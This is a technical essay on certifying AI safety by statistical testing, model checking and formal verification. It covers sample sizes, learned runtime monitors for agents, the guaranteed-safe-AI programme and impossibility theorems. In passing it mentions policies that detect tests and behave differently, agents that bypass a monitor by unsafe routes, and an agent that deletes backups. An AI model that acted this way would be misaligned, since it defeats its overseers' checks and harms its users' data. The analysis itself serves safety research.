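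Hoeffding's formula requires almost two trillion runs for an error of one in a million. A tester who sees no bad runs can get an upper bound of one in a million with far fewer runs. If the true risk is at least p, all n runs are clean with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below e^(−pn). Since e^(−pn) falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3, the risk after n clean runs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

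| Bound on the risk | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

If an agent takes ten minutes per run, three million runs take 57 years in total, although many can run in parallel. The tester also has to fix the plan in advance, because someone who starts again after every bad run will eventually get a clean series by luck, even with a dangerous policy. A plan that tolerates one bad run needs about 4.74 million runs for the one-in-a-million bound at 95% confidence.

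### Choosing between two risks

Often a certifier doesn't need an estimate, only a decision. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares two candidate risks, a low one p₀ and a high one p₁. After n runs with k bad ones, it computes how much better the high risk explains the data:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The ratio Λ starts at 1. If p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, each bad run doubles Λ and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.99. The test stops with the verdict "high" if Λ reaches 20 and "low" if it falls to 1/20. With no bad runs, the test returns "low" after 296 runs, and every bad run adds about 69 runs.

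Each verdict is wrong at most 5% of the time. If the true risk is 0.01 or less, Λ does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the true risk is 0.02 or more, the same argument applies to 1/Λ.

The interval between 0.01 and 0.02 is the *indifference region*, where either verdict counts as correct. The test therefore solves a gap problem whose two thresholds the user chooses. It takes roughly 320 runs on average if the true risk is 0.001, 900 if it is 0.01, and up to about 1,400 inside the indifference region. A test with a fixed number of runs needs nearly 1,600 for the same error rates. Halving the width of the region roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and no number of runs is enough to decide reliably if there is no gap between the thresholds.

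The gap theorem for probabilistic automata does not apply because it concerns the highest risk over infinitely many input sequences. Here the policy is fixed, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and every run ends after a set number of steps, so there is a single unknown number p. The number of runs needed depends only on the thresholds and the permitted error. The number of states, the size of the network and the policy's memory affect only how long each run takes. Sampling therefore suits recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, run the trained policy to find which memory states actually arise, then estimate how often the network misbehaves in them.

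The answer can always be wrong, because a dangerous policy can produce a clean sample by luck. Reducing the chance of this from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many clean runs, but no finite number of runs reduces it to zero. The 5% is the error rate of the test, not a probability about any particular policy. If a certifier uses this test on 200 policies that each have a risk of 0.02, up to ten of them may pass on average.

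When a property has no step limit, the tester has to cut runs off and bound the probability of what might happen later. In a finite chain, the tester can compute this bound from the number of states and the smallest transition probability. While a bad state is still reachable, a chain with four states reaches it within three steps with probability at least the cube of that smallest probability. For the warehouse robot, that is 0.02³, or 0.000008. By this bound, reducing the missed probability to 0.01 would take 1.7 million steps per run, although eight are enough for the robot that always retries. Even this bound is unavailable for a neural controller with continuous states, so testers normally set a finite horizon.

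### A racetrack, a cart and a drone

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, an early application of statistical model checking to neural networks. Timo Gros and colleagues (not the Gross of COOL-MC) introduced it in 2020. Their simulator models the task as an MDP and calls the network to choose each action, so it never has to build the full Markov chain.

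They tested it on Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle has to reach a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can change the vehicle's speed by one unit in each direction, but the change fails with probability 0.2, as on a slippery road. For every cell of the track, they estimated the probability of success or of a crash to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The results showed faults that were not visible in the training score. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average score rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another network always started from the same line in training and never learned to drive on the top part of a ring-shaped track.

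A finer grid increased the MDP to almost 150 million states, whereas the largest chain that Storm could check in the COOL-MC studies had 1.77 million. The number of runs per cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map because each run took more steps. Policies that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed needed few runs, and those in between needed more. Covering every cell still takes a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study took 158,377 processor hours.

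In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) run the test during training. They train a controller on a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and then test it on new random scenarios. If the controller breaks a safety limit or scores too low in a scenario, they add that scenario to the training set. Once the controller passes every scenario in a test, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat.

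They used a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables, and a drone with four rotors, with twelve. The first region for each was one that a standard mathematical argument certifies for a simple linear controller, under an approximate model. The last column covers four controllers trained by more usual reinforcement learning methods:

| System | Region of starting states | Violations, new method | Violations, other trained controllers |
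|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | original | 0% | 2.55–13.66% |
| Cart and pole | 6.14 times larger | 0% | 7.06–20.20% |
| Drone | original | 0% | 5.26–47.62% |
| Drone | 224 times larger | 0% | 14.95–54.05% |

The zeros mean that the test found no violations, which bounds the risk at 1% with 99% confidence. That confidence applies to a single test, but a loop that trains and tests repeatedly gives unsafe controllers several chances to pass by luck. After ten tests of unsafe controllers, the chance that at least one has passed can be almost 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the tests would correct for this.

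The guarantee also holds only for scenarios drawn as in the test, with starting states spread evenly over the region. A controller that always fails in one hundredth of the region has a 1% risk of failure in the test, but it fails every time if real runs always start there. If deployment makes no scenario more than R times as likely as it was in testing, the risk is at most R times the tested bound. Without such a limit, the test gives no bound for deployment. The guarantee can also fail if the policy recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and more test runs can't reveal this.

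The drone experiments include an example of such a failure. The two controllers from the first training stage passed the test on the original region, but neither completed a flight between waypoints in a more detailed simulator. This simulator modelled the drone differently, and the flight may have taken it outside the small region. The final controllers completed the same task and also flew the physical drone, even in wind from a powerful fan, where the linear controller failed. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a controller is ready for deployment. This is plausible, but results from two systems are little evidence for it.

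### Inputs that someone else chooses

If an attacker picks the inputs, the relevant risk is the highest over all ways of picking them, and a test with ordinary users doesn't measure it. One response is to sample attackers as well. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) samples strategies for an MDP using almost no computer memory. Each strategy is a random 32-bit number. In a state with several actions, the program hashes this number together with the state and uses the hash to select an action. The same number always selects the same action in the same state, so the program never has to store a table of choices.

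They sampled strategies to look for good trade-offs between objectives, such as speed and energy use, on 40 benchmark instances, with fewer than 10,000 strategies per experiment. For a scheduling model with 10.7 million states, the exact method took 15 minutes and sampling took 6 to 13 seconds, but the best sampled trade-offs were worse than the true optimum by a factor of more than 7. On a treasure-hunting task with 532,000 states, sampling came within a factor of 1.35 to 1.71 of the optimum.

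Sampling gives only a one-sided bound, because the sample may not include the best strategy. Suppose an attacker makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations causes harm. A random sample of 10,000 strategies then misses the attack 99% of the time. As with the search over input words, finding a dangerous strategy proves that the system is unsafe, but not finding one doesn't prove that it is safe.

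Testing 1,000 strategies at 95% confidence each can produce up to 50 wrong confidence intervals on average. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error probability among the strategies. Under Hoeffding's formula, each strategy then needs 2.9 times as many runs as it would without this correction.

### Estimating rare harms

Most bad outputs of a well-trained language model are too rare to show up in a small sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures this with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of requests for which a model gave at least one harmful answer:

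| Model | One answer, always the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers to every request, the paper uses *importance sampling*. The tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful answer x by the ratio

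(probability of x in the original model) / (probability of x in the altered model).

Suppose a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Each harmful answer sampled from the altered model then gets weight 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and the weighted average is 50 · 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

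The altered model comes from *activation steering*. The researchers record the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activity while the model generates text. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can also blend the altered model with the original at each token, or return to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for its paraphrases.

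Importance sampling can miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose a second kind of harm has probability 0.001 in the original model but only 0.00001 in the altered one. A sample of 500 runs almost never contains it, so the estimate is typically 0.0001 when the true total is 0.0011, and the error can't be detected from the sample. The method is correct on average only because the rare samples that do contain such a run give it a weight of 100, which makes their estimates far too high and offsets the usual underestimates.

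Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help here because it requires bounded weights, and mixing the two models equally at each of the first 50 tokens bounds the weights only by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Importance sampling is therefore better suited to finding and comparing risks than to certifying that a risk is low.

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into stages. If only one run in ten reaches the first stage, the tester copies those runs, continues them with fresh randomness, and counts how many reach the next stage. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1, so 1,000 runs per stage require 6,000 runs in all. The tester needs a good score for how close a run is to failure. If runs that look safe can fail suddenly, the early stages will discard runs that would have led to failure.

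*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to the internal activity of language models. Unlike importance sampling over inputs, this does not require calculating the probability of each input. But the method draws activity patterns from a distribution fitted to the network, so its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the fit is right.

All these estimates also depend on the program that classifies outputs as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated risk for a model that never causes harm will be about 0.0001. When harm is very rare, false flags can outnumber the real cases.

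### Markov chains learned from an agent's traces

Counting bad runs gives one number for the whole task, so an operator can't use it to judge whether an agent's half-finished run is likely to turn out bad. To judge that, one can estimate a Markov chain from recorded runs, or *traces*, and then apply a model checker to it.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for household agents and self-driving cars. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. If a robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is one *abstract state*, so three facts give at most eight states.

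The program then counts how often one abstract state follows another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", so the estimated probability is 16.85%. To avoid treating every unseen transition as impossible, the program adds 1 to the count of each transition that the expert considers possible. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the model checker's probability of staying safe from the current abstract state. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

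The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The results on a set of simulated household tasks were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stops the agent if the probability of safety is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevents most unsafe runs but also prevents most of the work. Warnings reduce unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserve about 80% of the completed tasks.

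In the driving tests, the monitor raised an alarm before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but every safe drive triggered a false alarm.

### What the error bound covers

Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's, with confidence 1 − δ. The amount of data needed depends on how much small errors in the transition probabilities change the computed probability of staying safe. Suppose that at each step a car crashes with probability 0.00001, reaches safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually crashing is 0.5. An estimate of 0.00002 for the crash transition is off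 by only 0.00001, but it raises the computed chance to 0.67.

A *conditioning number* B bounds this amplification. The error in the result is at most B times the largest error in any transition probability, so the number of visits each state needs grows with B². For the household agent, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the bound required between 530 and about 100,000 traces for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. For driving, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which makes the requirement impractical. A weaker theorem, which covers only the property the monitor checks, requires between 185 and 1,016 traces. Hoeffding's formula also gives 185 traces for the same precision when one just counts bad runs.

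The experiments used 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is too few for certification. They present the results as a test of usefulness. By Hoeffding's formula, 30 runs determine an overall risk only to within about 0.25. Thirty runs without unsafe behaviour rule out only risks above 9.5%. The drop in unsafe behaviour is evidence that the monitor helps on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

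More data would not remove the theorem's main assumption, that the abstract states form a Markov chain, meaning that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. The warehouse robot that retries once and then calls for help breaks this assumption if the abstraction leaves out whether it has already retried. In 1,000 typical runs, the box slips 700 times. The next state is *lift* 400 times, *drop* 100 times and *done* 200 times, so the learned chain has probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. In this chain, the choice between retrying and calling for help is random, but the robot always retries after the first slip and always calls after the second.

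The learned chain still gives the right overall risk, 0.128. Given enough traces, this is true of any agent whose runs all end, because the average flow into the bad state is the same in the chain as in the agent's runs. But counting the bad runs gives this number without a chain. The monitor needs the chain to make predictions in the middle of a run, and these can be wrong. For example, after a second slip, the learned chain gives a risk of 0.216, although the robot is about to call for help and the true risk is 0.

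The learned chain can also underestimate risk. An agent might delete a backup on every hundredth request, using a count that the abstraction omits. From long traces, the program learns a 1% chance of deletion per request, so the chain always gives a risk of about 10% over the next ten requests, even just before the hundredth request, when the true risk is 100%. More traces make the 1% estimate more precise but don't correct this error. The theorem bounds the distance between the learned chain and a true chain on the same abstract states, but no such true chain exists for this agent. Wang and colleagues state this limit. Adding the count to the abstraction would solve the problem, but a tester would first have to know about the count, and the extra states would require more data.

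A test of fit can detect some of these failures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to traces from seven agent frameworks, compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success, and finds no significant difference for any of the seven. This supports using the chains to predict when agents succeed, but a chain can match those times and still be wrong about what happens after a particular history. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds simpler machines that record which step directly follows which, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Because these machines contain only transitions seen in the traces, they can't show that an unseen transition is impossible.

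The monitor also changes the system that the chain describes. Wang and colleagues collect their traces before deployment, from an agent that receives no warnings, and don't update the chain afterwards. Once a warning enters the prompt, the agent may behave in ways that the traces don't contain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of tool-using agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it shows why a certifier should test the agent with the monitor on and count the bad runs again.

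## The proposal to certify advanced AI against a world model

Some AI researchers want the developers of powerful systems to supply the kind of certificate that model checkers produce for small robots and games. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with this aim. A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The last column below adapts one of their examples:

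| Component | Warehouse robot | AI that designs DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|
| World model: how outputs affect the world | the table of transition probabilities | how a sequence relates to disease |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | P≤0.15 [F drop] | no sequence that could help to make pathogens or toxins |
| Verifier: shows that the system meets the specification in the model | a program that solves the equations | a check that a sequence's risk is below a set bound |

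The world model is necessary because an output's harm depends on what it causes. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the danger if possible. The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier may approve its outputs one at a time.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. By this scale, the warehouse robot is already a small guaranteed safe system. Their other examples are more ambitious, ranging from translating software into a safer programming language to stabilising the climate.

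### What the funded work had produced by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies what the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

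The plan changed as AI advanced faster than expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand because Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, as general-purpose models would soon have many of the needed abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this strand went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

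Much of the funded work is theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who also work on the supermartingale certificates described earlier, lead two of the teams. On the applied side, a start-up interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct. ARIA's published account of the programme includes no certificate for a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world.

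In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives what he calls a toy example of a finished proof. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The example leaves out the hardest part of the proposal, the world model, because addition doesn't need one.

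### Theorems about all programs

Several papers argue that no adequate verifier can exist. Many of them use *Rice's theorem* of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given alignment criterion.

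*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the underlying argument with a program that must never open a safe. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and opens the safe when it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether any such program is safe would solve the halting problem. In one example, the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Proving this program safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

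The proof is correct, but it quantifies over all programs and allows unlimited time and memory. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is easy to prove safe. The proof also does not cover a neural network on its own, because the network reads an input of limited size and computes for a limited number of steps, so one could in principle try every input.

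Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, attribute the problem to the tools an agent can use. Their simplest agent uses a computer to run a program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. Suppose p is an interpreter that runs whatever program the user supplies and is not itself classed as dangerous. The agent then runs q exactly when the user's program halts, so no algorithm can decide which inputs are dangerous, even though the agent is fixed and fully known. This proof is also valid, and it covers all inputs with no limit on how long a tool may run. The paper's title is broader than this result, since an agent that can only call a calculator is easy to verify as safe.

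Pérez-Acle's own theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time:

| Rule | Can a gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes | no |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | no | no |
| Answer every request eventually | no | no |

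If a program opens the safe, a gatekeeper who watches long enough will see it happen. To check whether the program leaks the secret, the gatekeeper compares two runs. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped or may just be slow, and there is no general method for telling which. The theorem holds for all programs in a language that can express any computation, again assuming unlimited time and memory.

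A gatekeeper can still certify many programs. Pérez-Acle points out that it doesn't need to classify them all if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem cases proved to be adversarial rather than typical.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to extend the impossibility to finite machines. The paper relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list exactly the logical statements true in every finite structure. But the theorem concerns finite structures of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, but argues that a general AI would modify itself, so a certificate would have to cover its later versions too.

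On a computer with fixed memory, however, the AI's code is stored in that memory, so modifying the code is one more transition in the same finite system. The theorem doesn't apply unless the hardware can grow without limit. The paper also concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, which is false for individual systems. A program that prints 1, rewrites itself to print 2, then 3, and so on, never stops changing its behaviour, yet a short proof by induction shows that it never opens the safe. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every self-modifying program.

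*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single interactions instead of programs. An interaction consists of an input, an output and a policy that the output must satisfy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an interaction is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, if n is large enough, a given formal system can't prove any statement of the form "this interaction complies and has complexity above n". The result is correct and follows from a known limit on proving that anything has high Kolmogorov complexity.

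Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all complex interactions that comply, which doesn't follow. A verifier has to prove only that an interaction complies, not that it is complex. If the policy is "the commanded speed is at most 30 km/h", a program can read the speed and certify every compliant interaction, however complex the camera image in the input.

### Checking every input

Even a decidable question can take too much computation to answer. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) defines a policy as a function from inputs to outputs, and calls it perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. The paper states that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Questions in coNP are those whose "no" answers have short proofs, and here a single input that leads to a harmful output is such a proof.

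Deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is among the hardest problems in coNP. Any logical formula can be turned into a policy that reads its input as a list of true and false values and causes harm exactly when those values make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if no values do, and no known algorithm can decide that in polynomial time for every formula. This standard argument is correct if the inputs have a fixed length and a program can quickly compute the output and test it for harm. It doesn't require unbounded time. The result concerns checking all policies of this kind on all inputs, so a particular trained policy may still be easy to check.

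Yao also claims coNP-completeness for non-zero error tolerances, which would be a more serious obstacle. But the paper uses ε in two different ways. In one definition, ε is the share of inputs on which the policy is unsafe. In the other, a policy is "ε-robustly safe" if it avoids catastrophe on every input and on every point within distance ε of that input. Since the nearby points are also inputs, the second definition tolerates no catastrophic inputs, whatever the value of ε.

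Under the first definition, one harmful input does not prove that the policy fails, so the argument that the question is in coNP no longer works. A tester who accepts a small chance of error can bound the share of harmful inputs by sampling, however many inputs are possible.

### Requiring the system to halt

Melo and colleagues propose that the specification should require an AI system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. The designer has to build this in, for example with a timer, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

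If a deterministic program always halts, one can decide whether it is safe on a given input by running it to the end. But halting isn't enough to decide whether it is safe on all inputs. For example, a program might read a number n, run another computation for n steps, and take an unsafe action if that computation has finished by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if the other computation runs forever. The designer therefore has to limit the length of the input too.

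With both limits in place, the question is decidable, but the computation required can be prohibitive. Pérez-Acle proves that, for a time limit T, any checker that is always right must spend essentially all of T on some program. That is the time for a single input, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for agents with limited context and running time, even if the checker has the agent's full description. These are worst-case results, and a system with a simple structure may take much less computation to check.

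A timer also achieves little if the agent restarts with its notes from the previous session, because the sessions then form one long run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system again at the end of each limited period and shutting it down, or switching it to a safe mode, if verification fails.

### Building a system together with its proof

Melo and colleagues also suggest building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. Undecidability does not prevent this, because the designer chooses the program and the verifier only has to check a finished proof. Some safe designs cannot be proven safe in the chosen proof system, but the designer can do without them if the remaining designs are capable enough.

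The proof has to cover how the parts interact. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. They cite an experiment in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation.

The best evidence that this approach can work comes from conventional software. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann adds that writing proofs has scaled poorly to larger systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change this. Language models are even harder to verify because their behaviour comes from training. The checks described earlier left some probability unexamined even for a small manufacturing planner with outputs of at most 20 tokens.

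### Accepting a risk above zero

Agustín Martínez Suñe, the science and technology lead of ARIA's programme, says that a specification for guaranteed safe AI may include probabilities of harm. He is replying to critics who sometimes describe the approach as a promise of zero failures. A probabilistic specification takes much less computation to check when the system has limited running time and a known distribution of inputs, because statistical model checking is then enough.

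Allowing a margin of error does not make undecidable questions decidable. A program that opens the safe only after some deterministic computation finishes will open it with probability 0 or 1, so telling a risk below 1% from one above 99% is as hard as deciding whether the computation finishes. The gap theorem shows that a margin of error does not make the question decidable for finite probabilistic automata either, if the input can be arbitrarily long.

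### The model and the world

Even if a developer accepts all these limits and the verifier returns a valid proof, that proof is only about the model. If the warehouse robot's real gripper drops boxes more often than the model assumes, the certificate is still mathematically correct, but the true risk is higher. No theorem can rule out such an error without premises about the world, and only observation can support those premises.

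*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson expects the data about initial conditions to be too poor for strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one biological proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that even with a perfect theory of physics, one would need facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic.

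Proponents answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is only 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a failure probability below one in a million over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a billion. Establishing such a small ε purely by observation, with 95% confidence, would require about three billion independent steps without an error, and the result would apply only to situations like those observed.

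Another answer is to verify the system against a set of models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The model allows a range of behaviours, and the proof has to cover each of them. Suppose someone may bump into the warehouse robot during any retry, and a bump always makes it drop the box. The worst-case risk for a robot that always retries rises from 0.2 to 0.52. A robot that calls for help after every slip never retries, so its risk stays at 0.02. Verification against a conservative model can therefore still certify a design that avoids whatever the model can't predict.

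This works less well when the system's main job is dealing with people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author, presents the approach as a way to use AI that may be unsafe to talk to directly because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the set of behaviours includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost any message could lead to harm in some case, so the verifier would have to reject almost every message. With a narrower set, the proof depends on a psychological theory that may be wrong.

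Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a certificate must hold for everything the system might do. An AI can also cause an accident without an accurate world model.

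Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is useful because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true. If a proof bounds the risk at one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the certificate can't support an overall bound much below 1%.

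Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, discusses algorithms that retain every model that is consistent with the data so far and accept a new policy only if it is provably an improvement in all of them. These algorithms need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces. Delgrange also describes a delivery robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier has to treat the route as uncertified until there is more data.

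Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in operation and switch to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model still holds. This answers a commenter on the reply to critics, who objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The monitor can also fail, as monitors of neural controllers often did when the change was small. And it cannot prevent a harm that is itself the first observation to contradict the model.

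The world-model objection is weakest for software, because a programming language can have an exact mathematical definition. ARIA's move to cybersecurity took the programme to the area where accurate models are easiest to find, though ARIA gave other reasons for the move. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. But verified software still runs on hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

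## Which alignment properties can be stated and checked

A certifier needs a specification even with an accurate world model and a sound verifier. "The robot drops the box" is easy to specify because it describes a set of states. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, also covers whether a system is honest, whether people can switch it off, and whether it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Some of these properties translate directly into PCTL. Others require comparing two chains, choosing goals, or supplying a label that no model contains.

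### No listed harmful action

Suppose a company lists the actions that its software agent must never take, such as deleting backups, sending money or publishing code. Let *harm* label every state that follows such an action. The requirement for one run of up to 200 steps is then

P≤0.001 [F≤200 harm].

A limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is a bounded-horizon reachability property, the easiest class to check. A model checker can compute the probability exactly in a known finite model, and a certificate can bound it when states are continuous. Without a model, 2,995 independent test runs with no failures support an upper bound of 0.001 on that probability with 95% confidence.

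The hard part is listing everything to forbid. A formula that forbids deleting a backup doesn't forbid overwriting it with an empty file. People also tend to state such rules in ordinary language, which someone has to translate into formulas. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although such translations are usually valid as code. A checker accepts a valid formula even if it has the wrong meaning, so its result can be correct for the formula but wrong for the intended rule. Better models may translate better, and Dantas and colleagues warn that further studies are likely to change most of the survey's figures substantially.

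### Stopping when asked

Let *asked* label the states in which someone has just told the system to stop. The requirement needs one probability inside another:

P≥1 [G (asked → P≥0.99 [F≤5 halted])].

The formula means that, with probability 1, whenever someone asks the system to stop, the probability that it halts within the next five steps is at least 0.99. If the system must also stay off once it halts, P≥1 [G halted] can replace *halted*.

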